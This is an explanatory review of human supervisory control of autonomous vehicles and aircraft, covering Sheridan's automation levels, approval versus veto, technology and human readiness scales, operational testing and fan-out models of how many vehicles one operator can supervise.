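# Technology readiness and operational testing in human supervisory control of autonomous systems

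## What supervisory control is, and what has to be ready

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches the work and steps in when something goes wrong, while machines carry out the task themselves. For example, one operator may oversee a fleet of warehouse robots that move on their own, and shut them down if there is a problem. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the warehouse example to illustrate a human "on the loop", meaning someone who oversees a system without being part of its normal operation.

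Armed forces want the same arrangement for aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, largely to reduce the number of people needed. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) covered 53 works for Canada's defence research agency and found that most unmanned vehicles still needed several people each. Having one operator control several vehicles was a research goal that no military had yet reached.

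Good vehicles are only part of what supervisory control needs. A fleet may run for a year without a collision while nobody knows whether its operator would notice a single robot that had begun to malfunction four hours into a quiet night shift.

### The operator's tasks

The usual definition of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remote manipulators for the deep sea and space. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes his strictest version, in which one or more operators intermittently give subgoals to a computer and receive information from it, while the computer "closes an inner control loop" through motors, sensors and the task itself.

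A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A robot keeping to the middle of an aisle measures its distance from the shelves, compares it with the correct distance, turns its wheels slightly and measures again, many times a second. Someone who drives the robot from a screen is part of that cycle and cannot leave it. A supervisor works outside it, in a slower cycle of giving a subgoal, checking the result after a while and giving another.

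Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, also used a looser definition that includes systems in which a computer turns an operator's broad commands into detailed control actions without immediately reporting back. They focused on the intelligent computer between the person and the process, likening it to a knowledgeable member of staff. The strict definition is more useful for vehicles, because a vehicle has to keep sensing and moving between commands.

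Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five tasks, which *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists in the order they normally occur. Suppose one operator has three unmanned aircraft and a stretch of coast to search.

1. Plan: before anything takes off, the operator divides up the coast and decides how low to fly and what to do if an aircraft loses its radio link.
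2. Instruct: the operator puts that plan into a form the computers can act on.
3. Monitor: the operator watches for failures and for departures from the plan.
4. Intervene: the operator corrects, redirects or stops an aircraft.
5. Learn: the operator uses what happened to plan the next search better.

In *Automation*, Sheridan expands the list to six by adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This is sensible because an operator can see that an aircraft is off course without knowing why.

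The tasks also depend on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that how much monitoring and intervention a mission needs depends on the quality of the planning and instruction, and that more complex missions need more of both. A trial that begins with the aircraft already flying a plan the experimenters wrote therefore leaves out much of the operator's job, and may make the rest look easier than it is.

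### Between remote driving and full autonomy

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a console. Full autonomy requires no person. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, places supervised systems between the two and divides them into levels. At the lowest level, the person sets a target state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it, much as cruise control holds a speed. At the highest, the robot works like a human expert and consults a person when it needs to. Li adds that people supervise dangerous work more closely regardless of what the machine can do, so in practice "autonomy is always supervised".

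Distance is one practical reason to prefer supervision to remote driving. When a signal takes a second or more to make the round trip, a remote driver always reacts to outdated information. If the controls also push back on the driver's hand to convey what the distant arm is touching, the delayed force can make the whole system unstable. Drivers cope by moving a little, waiting to see what happened, and moving again. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recalls that experiments in the 1960s showed supervisory control could avoid the problem, because the fast control loop runs at the remote end, where there is no delay, and only goals and reports travel between the two ends. One command station can therefore supervise many robots, since none of them needs continuous manual control.

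Real systems move back and forth along this range. The Department of Defense describes a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over and signals a control room when it detects a construction crew. A remote operator takes it through the single open lane, and then it resumes driving itself. Testers of such a vehicle have to examine the handovers as well as the driving, including the case in which the vehicle stops and signals but nobody answers.

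An important distinction in supervisory control is whether the operator must approve an action or may only veto it. The distinction goes back to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level five, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it picks an action, tells the human and goes ahead unless the human stops it. If the operator does nothing, the vehicle therefore waits at level five but acts at level six.

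Suppose eight vehicles each propose an action every two minutes. An operator who has to approve every action gets four proposals a minute, which leaves fifteen seconds for each and no time to look at anything else. If the operator falls behind, vehicles stand idle. If the operator has a veto instead, the vehicles never wait, but actions the operator had no time to read go ahead along with those the operator judged sound. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, will usually look larger under veto, but part of that gain may come from actions the operator never reviewed.

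The length of the veto window matters too. In the 1978 wording, as Tsamados and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the later version that Chen and colleagues print, the human has only "a limited amount of time". Missile defence is the extreme case. The Department of Defense concedes that a person may have too few seconds to respond effectively, and may also trust the system blindly or not at all. A veto that nobody could use in time is hard to count as supervision, so a system's level on the scale does not show that its supervision works. Tsamados and colleagues also note that nobody has given proper guidance on fitting the levels to particular settings, and that even the scale's originators have lost some enthusiasm for them.

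### Four things that can be ready or unready

Take the vehicle that pulls over at the roadworks. For it to get through safely, four things have to be in order.

The vehicle must recognise the construction crew, stop in a sensible place and send its signal. The interface must show the operator where the vehicle is, why it stopped and what surrounds it, quickly enough to be useful. The operator must know how the vehicle behaves, when to doubt it and how to drive it by hand. Someone must also have set the procedures and staffing, including who answers the call, how soon, what that person may order the vehicle to do, and how many people are on duty when a storm stops twenty vehicles at once. Any one of these can be ready years after the others. Engineers rate technology and its fitness for human users on separate nine-level scales, the technology readiness level (TRL) and the human readiness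 level (HRL).

An experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2008), which Chen and colleagues summarise, gives some reason to doubt that operators will adapt easily to automation. Participants supervised a simulated process while an automated aid, which was occasionally wrong, diagnosed faults for them. The aid helped overall, both with diagnosis and with a second task done at the same time. But about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had worked with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual control. Measuring the aid's average accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

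The US Army's Patriot shows what happens when a system is in service with some of the four ready and others not. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can engage them with little human action. Its crew supervises automation in the sense that Sheridan defined. The Army had fielded the equipment and was relying on it, yet Patriot has a history of firing on friendly forces and of reporting "ghost" targets that did not exist. Tsamados and colleagues, who draw on Sheridan's account, trace part of this record to a poor understanding of human limits in supervisory control. After an investigation, the Army admitted that training standards were missing, that the procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost situation awareness of the aircraft on their displays, meaning their knowledge of what was there and what it was about to do.

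Two of those three admissions concern training and procedures, which no further work on the missile would have fixed. The third could be due to the display, the training or the dullness of watching. The word "part" also matters, because a ghost target begins as an error by the machine. Patriot was a mature system with faults of its own, but its supervision was much less mature and so ill-prepared to catch them.

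In September 2025 the Department of Defense still called human oversight, interfaces and even documentation "immature" for its autonomous systems, and found little to borrow from civilian fields. One reason it gives is that there are few experienced operators of such systems, and no past battles fought with them, to learn from. Another is that projects developing autonomy often have few resources for measuring how people perform with it.

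### Who tests, with whom and under what conditions

Developmental testing is done while a system is being developed, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Operational testing is done to learn whether typical users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions. For example, a specification might require a warning ten seconds before each automatic action and a stop command that reaches the vehicle within one second. A developmental test with a stopwatch can check both requirements, but an operational test is needed to find out whether an operator who is also answering the radio makes any use of those ten seconds. A system can pass the developmental test and fail the operational one even if no one has made a mistake.

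The Department of Defense now wants its testers to test continuously, from early research until well after fielding, instead of treating developmental and operational testing as separate stages, because software may change every week or even every day. The two kinds of testing still have different aims, even when one event supplies data for both. Frequent changes can also make supervision harder, because what an operator learned last month about how the vehicles behave may no longer be true.

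Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated elements. Live elements are real people using real equipment outdoors; virtual elements are people in simulators who share an artificial environment; and constructive elements are wholly simulated forces that respond to human inputs. One real aircraft and seven simulated ones can appear on the same screen. This gives an operator a full load inexpensively, but the simulated aircraft will fail only in ways their programmers anticipated.

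A simulation-only prototype is an interface or control method that people have tried only with simulated vehicles. A field exercise puts real vehicles outdoors or on a training site, usually with the developers or their sponsor in charge. Sheridan and Hennessy compared research settings like these forty years ago, and their reasoning still holds up. A researcher who watches a real system sees its true complexity but cannot control it, and may wait a long time for an emergency. In a realistic simulation, the researcher can cause overloads and failures, but the equipment and training are expensive. Small laboratory tasks are cheap and well controlled, but they may leave out the condition that matters, and their results are hard to apply to full-scale operations. Sheridan and Hennessy advised working at all of these levels and checking the results of each against the others. Vehicle research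 was slow to follow this advice. In 2012, Bray-Miners and colleagues were still urging a new Canadian laboratory to study operators with real vehicles.

Sheridan and Hennessy held that experienced participants are essential, and warned that researchers have to allow for differences in operators' individual styles. Participants should also be representative users, meaning that they share the relevant characteristics of the people who will actually use the system, such as their training, their age, and perhaps their eyesight and other duties. The engineer who designed the interface has a lot of experience with it, but is a poor guide to how the warehouse's night shift will manage.

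A test result also holds only for certain tasks and conditions. The operational envelope is the set of tasks and conditions within which a system can operate safely. Car makers use a similar concept, the operational design domain. Tsamados and colleagues discuss a proposal to use an extended form of it to determine when a human must step in. They object that nobody can list all the relevant conditions of a complex environment beforehand. The objection is fair, but a partial list is better than none. Some limits are obvious once stated. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle designed for American roads with full lane markings, which might later have to work in Britain, where traffic drives on the other side, or on roads with no markings.

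For supervised vehicles, the envelope has to include the operator. A finding that one trained person managed four vehicles in daylight, over a good radio link and with no other duties, gives little assurance that one person could manage six, or the same four at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether supervision is ready, and they answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
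|---|---|
| Readiness ratings | How far has anyone demonstrated the technology, and its fitness for the people who will use it? |
| Predictive models | How many vehicles should one operator be able to supervise, given how much attention each needs? |
| Operator measurements | How heavy is the operator's workload, and how well does the operator understand what the vehicles are doing? |
| Simulator experiments | How does performance change with the interface, the number of vehicles or the reliability of the automation? |
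| Field exercises | Does the arrangement still work with real vehicles, real radio links and real weather? |
| Independent operational tests | Can typical users do the job with the system under realistic conditions? |
| Service records | What goes wrong, and how often, once people use the system every day? |

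## Readiness scales for technology and for human use

A manager deciding whether to keep funding a new system will often see its technology readiness level (TRL), and perhaps its human readiness level (HRL), before any test report.

### How the second scale came about

NASA engineers were thinking in terms of readiness levels as early as 1969, during the Apollo programme, according to Salazar, See and colleagues in *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*. A NASA researcher drew up a seven-level scale in the mid-1970s. *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level (HRL)* explains that space programmes had become more complex, and the agency wanted a consistent way to judge how a new technology might affect a project's cost, schedule and technical risk. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen formally defined the levels in 1989. The scale later grew to nine levels, and the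 Pentagon was using it by the late 1990s.

A technology can work as designed and still perform poorly when people use it. Judi See, a human factors engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who later led the writing of the HRL standard, illustrates this with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, in *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (2020). By her account, the US Army fielded the missile at TRL 9, but its designers had assumed that soldiers would operate it perfectly. Firing it took 18 steps, and with soldiers operating it, the probability of a kill was 30% lower than the designers had planned. The 30% figure comes from a 1986 newspaper story, and the TRL must be See's own label, since the Pentagon did not use the scale until a decade later. The example still shows that a TRL does not measure how well people can use a technology.

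Hector Acosta proposed a matching scale for human use at an aerospace medicine meeting in 2010. Eric Phillips, whose master's thesis Acosta supervised, developed it into nine levels the same year, and two working groups refined it between 2015 and 2020. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society then made it a formal standard. The society's 2021 draft, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process*, pairs each human readiness level with one technology readiness level.

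| Level | Technology readiness (TRL) | Human readiness (HRL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic principles of human performance and behaviour |
| 2 | A concept or application | Human-centred concepts and design guidelines |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical functions | Requirements for supporting the people who will use the technology |
| 4 | Laboratory test of components | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of design options |
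| 5 | Test of components in a relevant environment | Trials of prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the mission |
| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype in a relevant environment | Mature design, after trials in high-fidelity simulation or the real setting |
| 7 | Demonstration of a system prototype in an operational environment | Full test in an operational environment, with system hardware and software and representative users |
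| 8 | Completed system, qualified by test and demonstration | Full test and approval of people and completed system together, in mission operations |
| 9 | Success in actual missions | Successful use across the operational envelope, with systematic monitoring of human performance |

Human readiness in this sense is a property of the technology, so the standard does not cover whether a particular operator is rested or alert on the day. It does cover staffing and training, which assessors examine from HRL 3 onwards along with the interface and its safety. For the self-driving vehicle at the roadworks, a single HRL therefore has to cover the interface, the operator's training and the procedures together, and readers cannot tell from it which of these is less ready.

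Human factors experts assign the HRL by working through yes/no questions for each level. The version that Salazar and colleagues describe had 74 questions, compared with 125 in the US Department of Energy's tool for TRLs. According to *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, by Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, a system's HRL is the last level at which the assessors can answer yes to every question.

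### The steps that matter for a supervisor

In the earlier example of an operator who searches a stretch of coast with three unmanned aircraft, the developers may test the console on anyone at hand up to HRL 4, including students, colleagues, retired specialists and members of the design team. These people can find a badly placed button, but they are not representative users.

At HRL 5 the test participants must be independent of the design team and closer to the real users in skills and background, though HFES allows that they may not yet match those users fully. In a passage published for comment in December 2023, HFES (2023) said more firmly that convenience samples are no longer acceptable from this level on.

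HRL 5 requires only part-task simulation, in which developers divide the mission into smaller pieces and need not test them together or in their natural order. This gap matters more for supervision than for most kinds of work, because an operator may find it easy to redirect an aircraft, read a camera image and answer the radio separately, but fail when all three fall within the same ten seconds.

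HRL 6 closes that gap by having fully representative users work with a functional prototype through the whole range of tasks, including emergencies. Assessors give objective measurements priority over opinions. Testing can take place in the real setting or a high-fidelity simulation, so an interface that people have tried only with simulated vehicles can reach HRL 6. It can go no higher, because HRL 7 requires operational hardware and software. But HFES also describes the human-centred design as "essentially finished" at HRL 6. A developer could therefore follow the standard exactly and settle the design of a three-aircraft console before any operator had supervised a real aircraft with a failing radio link.

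At HRL 7, representative users carry out the full range of tasks in an operational environment with the final development system. At HRL 8, they do so with the production version before full-rate production begins. At HRL 9, the developers or owners must keep monitoring how people perform once the system is in service.

The wording of HRL 8 has changed. The 2021 text requires that "total human-system performance" be tested and validated, while the version that Handley and colleagues print requires that the "human systems design" be tested and verified. Engineers generally use verification for checking a system against its requirements and validation for checking that it does its job, which is close to the difference between developmental and operational testing. If the change is deliberate, it weakens HRL 8 for supervisory control, because a console can meet every requirement even when the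 operator and vehicles together search the coast badly.

### When the two ratings differ

Ideally both ratings rise together. When they do not, the standard offers a matrix that converts each pair of ratings into a level of programme risk. The table below shows the part of the matrix that matters most for a system approaching service, taken from the 2021 draft. In three cells the figure and the explanation beside it disagree, so the table gives both.

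| | TRL 5 | TRL 6 | TRL 7 | TRL 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL 4 | Medium | High (text: very high) | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 5 | Low | Medium (text: high) | High (text: very high) | Very high |
| HRL 6 | Low | Low | High | Very high |
| HRL 7 | Not possible | Not possible | Low | High |

According to the draft's text, a one-level lag in human readiness is a medium risk up to TRL 5, a two-level lag is a high risk, and a lag of three or more levels is a very high risk. From TRL 6, a one-level lag is already a high risk and a lag of two or more levels is a very high risk. In the figure, this stricter rule takes full effect only at TRL 8. The published standard differs from the draft in at least some respects, since the contents HFES lists for it include an appendix on process that the draft lacks. Anyone who wants to write the matrix into a contract should use the published standard for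 the cells where the text and figure disagree.

Suppose the coastguard's three aircraft have flown as a complete prototype off a real coast, which puts them at TRL 7. So far only the manufacturer's engineers and some students have used the console, one part of the task at a time, which is HRL 4. This combination carries a very high risk, according to both the figure and the text, because the engineering design is mostly fixed at TRL 7. If coastguard officers miss alarms whenever two aircraft need help at once, the best remedy may be to make the aircraft circle until an officer is free, which means changing the flight software. HFES cites estimates from the 1990s that a change can cost 60 to 100 times more once the design is final, so the manufacturer will be tempted to add a day of training instead.

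If the company instead runs full-mission simulations with coastguard officers, including lost links and simultaneous alarms, it can reach HRL 6. The risk falls only to high, because no officer has yet supervised the real aircraft. The risk becomes low once the same officers have done the whole job with the real system at sea.

A low risk rating in the matrix means that technology development and human readiness work are at similar stages. A concept at TRL 2 and HRL 2 is therefore rated low risk even though it is not ready for service. HFES supports the matrix with an argument about schedules and frozen designs, but does not count how many past programmes ran into trouble at each combination of levels.

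Human readiness can also run ahead of technology readiness. Boring (2022), in *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels*, gives the civil example of an advanced nuclear control room whose automation is largely simulated. Operators may perform very well in it, but the regulator cannot license it until someone builds automation that behaves like the simulation. Boring thinks this is less dangerous than the reverse, in which a reactor's hardware matures before anyone has worked out how people will run it and the licence has to wait. Designers of supervised fleets are prone to letting human readiness run ahead, because simulated vehicles are much cheaper than real ones. In the draft matrix, a console at HRL 6 paired with vehicles whose autonomy is still at TRL 4 is a medium risk. That seems lenient if the simulated vehicles need help far less often than the real ones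 will.

### From standard to policy

The American National Standards Institute approved the HRL standard in September 2021. Uptake until then had been poor. Moens (2021), in *Ready for Takeoff?*, noted that system developers and project managers had still not adopted HRLs more than a decade after they were first presented.

Two years later the position had improved only a little. Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology*, reviewed the literature from 2010 to 2022 as part of work with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on air traffic systems. They found 14 case studies, all of which considered retrospectively what HRLs would have changed in a finished or advanced project. No report described an organisation that had built the scale into a large acquisition process and used it successfully from the start. The cases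 closest to supervisory control were the ground control station of the Predator unmanned aircraft and a robotic system for maintenance inspection, whose technology was more mature than its readiness for human use.

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 requires the Department of Defense to consider building the standard into its procedures and to report the HRL of all its major development and acquisition programmes, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). HFES, which wrote the scale, presents these requirements as the result of several years of its own lobbying.

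On 1 August 2025 the Pentagon announced its adoption of the standard. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), Chris DeLuca, its director of specialty engineering, said that the department had previously had no way to quantify how mature the human side of a programme was. According to the announcement, programmes "can" apply the scale within their existing engineering processes. It does not mention a minimum HRL that a system must reach before purchase or fielding.

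Most reported uses since then are in Army software. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, a human factors engineer at the contractor CACI, has applied the scale to four programmes for commanding field artillery, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*. Congress has also required the FAA to review the standard, and the agency is deciding how to use it. Marjorie Censer, reporting from an aerospace conference in Orlando in 2026, quotes See's forecast that "a whole slew" of contractors will follow because the scale will appear in their contracts. That may well happen, but it would show only that contractors were complying, because contracts could spread the scale whether or not it improved anything. None of these reports describes a live programme in which one person supervises several vehicles.

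### Variants for autonomy, driving and AI

The ordinary HRL questions are general enough to apply to a radio or a rifle. *Applying the HRL Scale to Human-Machine Teaming* (See, 2020) argues that they also apply to people who work with autonomous machines. It keeps the nine levels unchanged and picks out the most relevant questions. At HRL 3 the assessor asks whether the developers have evaluated alternative ways of dividing the work between person and machine, and at HRL 5 whether they have revisited the division.

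For a supervised fleet, that would include the choice between requiring the operator's approval and giving the operator only a veto. A team that followed See's questions would compare the two at HRL 3 and again at HRL 5, after independent users had tried the prototype. This improves on the TRL scale, which does not cover this choice. But See states that the scale does not prescribe how to design the team. A developer could answer yes to both questions and still choose a veto window that no operator can use.

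Automated driving has a better-known scale that people easily mistake for a readiness scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to what the driver and the car each do. At level 2 the driver must supervise all the time. At level 3 the driver may attend to something else but must take over when the car requests it. The SAE level defines the driver's task but does not measure whether drivers can perform it, so a level 3 car might be at HRL 2 or at HRL 9. The two scales are more informative together. For a level 3 car, HRL 6 would require trials with ordinary drivers across the whole range of conditions, including a takeover request at roadworks after forty minutes of inattention.

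*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) gives each HRL a technical and a social exit criterion for systems built on machine learning. Its example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs from written failure records. To leave HRL 5, the developers must show that the model's rankings agree with those of experts on a subset of the records. They must also watch maintenance staff use the prototype to set priorities in simulated scenarios. At HRL 9, the owners keep checking the model for bias and the staff for problems using it. The example is hypothetical, and Yalim and Handley report no results from carrying it out.

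Yalim and Handley's most useful addition is the idea that a rating can go out of date. Because retraining can change how a model behaves, they want assessors to repeat the HRL checks after every significant update and to record usability and trust for each version. They concede that nobody has defined "significant", which is a problem for vehicles whose software may change weekly. They also concede that checks fixed in advance may not detect complacency that develops in an operator over months of faultless running.

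The paired criteria raise an old question about whether to merge the scales. Austrian and colleagues report that when See and two colleagues interviewed 26 designers and developers at Sandia, the preferred option was a single TRL scale with added human criteria. The staff feared another burden on already overloaded engineering processes. In slides on that option, See objected that it ties together two independent things, and that a project reusing hardware would start at a high TRL and skip the human questions at the lower levels. The second objection applies directly to supervision, where a common project is to give one operator four aircraft of a type that has flown for years. On a merged scale, the aircraft's long record could hide the fact that the operator's job is new.

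Another weakness of the HRL is that it does not separate how well people perform from how much testing the developers have done. Two less-used schemes do, though both are more cumbersome than a single number. Michael O'Neil designed a framework for the US Coast Guard in 2014 that gives each area, such as training or staffing, two ratings. One scores the area's effect on the performance of the whole system from 1 to 5, and the other records whether the work is behind, on or ahead of schedule. The Human Readiness Assessment, which Austrian and colleagues also describe, scores situation awareness, usability and workload numerically and maps the results to TRLs and HRLs.

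### How much a rating is worth

An HRL is mainly a label for completed work, as the Army's own showcase for the scale illustrates. Handley and colleagues describe software that soldiers on foot use to request artillery fire from a handheld device. The software had reached HRL 9 when the Army decided to put a version into vehicles. The assessors started that version at HRL 1 because the hardware, the users' roles and their tasks were all different, even though the graphical interface carried over. It had reached HRL 5 when Handley and colleagues wrote. In its most recent usability test, 13 issues missed the target of at least 85% of soldiers rating a task as easy.

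The 13 failures are compatible with the rating because HRL 5 requires the developers to complete an evaluation that informs the design, and they had done so. A manager who saw only the rating would not know about the failures. The target also changed from task success to ease. Handley and colleagues justify the target by expecting trained soldiers to complete critical tasks at the first attempt 85% of the time, but the failures they report are low ratings of ease, and a soldier may find a task easy and do it wrong.

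The restart at HRL 1 is the best precedent available for supervised vehicles, where small changes can alter the operator's job. Going from three aircraft to six doesn't change the hardware, but it doubles the number of things that can go wrong at once. By the Army team's reasoning, a new set of tasks needs a new rating, though probably not from level 1, since the console and the users stay the same. HFES includes the operational envelope in its definition of HRL 9 and requires the full range of scenarios from HRL 6 onward, so every high rating applies to a particular list of conditions, which the number alone does not show.

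The levels are also ordinal, so the steps between them need not be the same size. Moving from HRL 1 to 2 may take a literature review and some interviews, whereas moving from 6 to 7 takes real vehicles, a training site and a crew. Yet the mismatch matrix counts levels, treating a lag of two as the same amount of missing work everywhere on the scale. Its stricter colours from TRL 6 upwards, which were set by judgement, partly correct for this.

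The working group that completed the scale ran a small test of whether assessors would agree when using it. Each member read a historical case in which a system had caused trouble for its users, then looked for the first HRL question that would have exposed the problem. The group compared these choices with an expert's. Salazar and colleagues describe the test's design but give no score. The members had been developing the scale, knew the field, and were looking for a problem they already knew existed. Rating a live project, whose problems nobody has found yet, is a different and harder task.

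The index they chose, usually written r_wg, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. In its common form it is

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the ratings and σ² is the variance to expect if the raters picked at random. With nine equally likely levels, σ² = (9² − 1)/12, or about 6.7. Suppose that three assessors rate the coastguard's console at 5, 6 and 7. Their variance is 1, so the index is 0.85, which looks respectable. But if the aircraft are at TRL 7, the assessor who chose 7 has reported a low risk and the other two a high or very high one. On a scale with such consequences at a single step, even good average agreement can leave a decision depending on who did the rating.

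In *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, Handley (2025) points out that the standard defines the levels but no process for producing the data behind them. Each organisation therefore relies on its own process, and one company might base an HRL 6 rating on forty operators while another uses six. The standard also assumes that trained experts will tailor the questions to the system, but Austrian and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that people with much less training may use it.

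There is no evidence that ratings predict results in service. The supporting studies show that the scale's contents match other human factors standards, and that its questions would have identified known problems if someone had asked them at the time. The second kind of study is a weak test because researchers choose cases in which they already know human factors went wrong. A fair test would rate many projects early and follow them into service, including those that go well. Yalim and Handley, who favour the scale, wrote in 2025 that its support still consisted of case studies and theoretical argument, and that robust evidence of fewer errors or lower costs was needed. Handley and colleagues argue by analogy that because research links mature technology to better control of costs and delays, and attention to human factors to fewer errors, attention to both should give better systems. This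 is plausible and supports doing the human factors work, but it doesn't show whether the rating adds anything.

Boring tries to connect low HRLs to error rates with a method from the nuclear industry, which multiplies a basic error rate by factors for bad conditions. The basic rate is 1 in 1,000. A highly complex task multiplies it by 5 and a missing or misleading interface by 50, which gives 0.001 × 5 × 50 = 0.25, or one error in every four attempts. Boring warns that the uncertainty is large. Another problem is that the multipliers describe bad interfaces, while a low HRL describes an interface that people have hardly tested, which may be excellent. The calculation shows how high the error rate might be if an untested interface turns out to be bad, but it doesn't show that the HRL tracks the error rate.

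Boring's other point, that rarer errors are less likely to show up in a trial, casts more doubt on high ratings. To be 95% confident that operators fail to stop a straying vehicle no more than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 successful stops in a row, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. For a limit of one failure in 10, 29 successes are enough. Few programmes could stage 3,000 realistic emergencies, so an HRL of 8 will usually rest on a selection of scenarios. Boring recommends using error models to choose the worst cases, and using such models at every level of the scale.

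Defenders of the HRL have a reasonable answer to much of this. See's main argument is that accidents are a lagging indicator because they happen once a system is in service, while the HRL can reveal problems during design. Its questions prompt people to consider the user while the product can still be changed. Once the design is set, See says in the Sandia account, "what you're left to do is train the user". Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, adds that generals already understood TRLs, so a matching scale lets them see at once how much human factors work a programme has done. On this view, the number gets the attention of people who will never read a workload study, and the standard requires documented evidence to support it for readers who want the detail.

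That defence works better for low ratings than for high ones. An HRL of 3 beside a TRL of 7 is close to proof that nobody has properly tested the system with its users, and a manager can act on it without a validation study. An HRL of 8 shows that assessors accepted a set of tests, but the value of those tests depends on which operators, how many vehicles and which failures they included. Censer reports that Sylvain Bruni, of the company Aptima, went further at the Orlando conference and said that a programme whose human readiness lags "is going to fail". No data supports that strong a claim, and the Army has kept plenty of awkward equipment in service, including the Stinger.

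Buyers who use a readiness level at purchase milestones can easily make it more useful by recording the test conditions with it. If the coastguard's file reads "HRL 7, one operator, three aircraft, daylight, software version 4", the next official knows which test report to ask for and that nobody has yet rated the system with a fourth aircraft.

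## Models that predict how many vehicles one person can supervise

The coastguard may want to know whether one officer could supervise a fourth aircraft, or a seventh. It could run a trial, but it would have to repeat the trial at every fleet size, with enough officers to average out their differences. Olsen and Wood argue in *Fan-out* that when tasks last from 20 minutes to several hours, this soon takes an unrealistic amount of time. A model gives an estimate from a few measurements, sometimes before the console exists.

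### The basic formula

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* describes the vehicle's effectiveness as a curve that falls from the moment the operator turns away. Neglect time ends when the curve crosses a minimum the designers have chosen. More obstacles make the curve fall faster, so neglect time depends on the setting as well as the vehicle. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to grasp the vehicle's situation, decide what to do and give the command.

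With one aircraft, the operator's work is a repeating cycle of interaction time (IT) followed by neglect time (NT). The operator is free during the neglect time and can use it to attend to other aircraft, each of which takes one interaction time. The number that fit is NT/IT, and adding the original aircraft gives the fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

If an aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others like it during those 120 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, is 7.

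A high fan-out is not always desirable, because it can result from using slower vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the vehicle down, since a slower vehicle takes longer to run into trouble. When Olsen and Wood tried five speeds on one type of simulated robot, fan-out was 4.4 at the slowest and 1.6 at the fastest. The slow robots were easier to supervise, but each covered less ground.

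Neglect time is also hard to measure accurately. Olsen and Wood first put robots at random places in a simulated maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept going. This method consistently overestimated neglect time, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. In their races, eight people at a time searched mazes, and each person had 18 robots available. Fan-out averaged 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 with robots that planned a way around. With fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1 with the same interface.

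### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

The figure of seven aircraft holds only if they need help one at a time, as if scheduled. According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), the operator must also never be idle while a vehicle needs attention and must always attend to the right one.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped these assumptions. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what to do about it, which they count as part of interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator helps another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add both of these into a waiting time (WT):

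FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the coastguard's fan-out falls from 7 to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell tested a formula that includes waiting times in its estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated strike aircraft with one of four levels of computer help. Queues caused waits of 35 seconds on average, while problems that the operator had not noticed caused waits of 264 seconds. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%. The 36% cut came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users were so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected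 the aircraft. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

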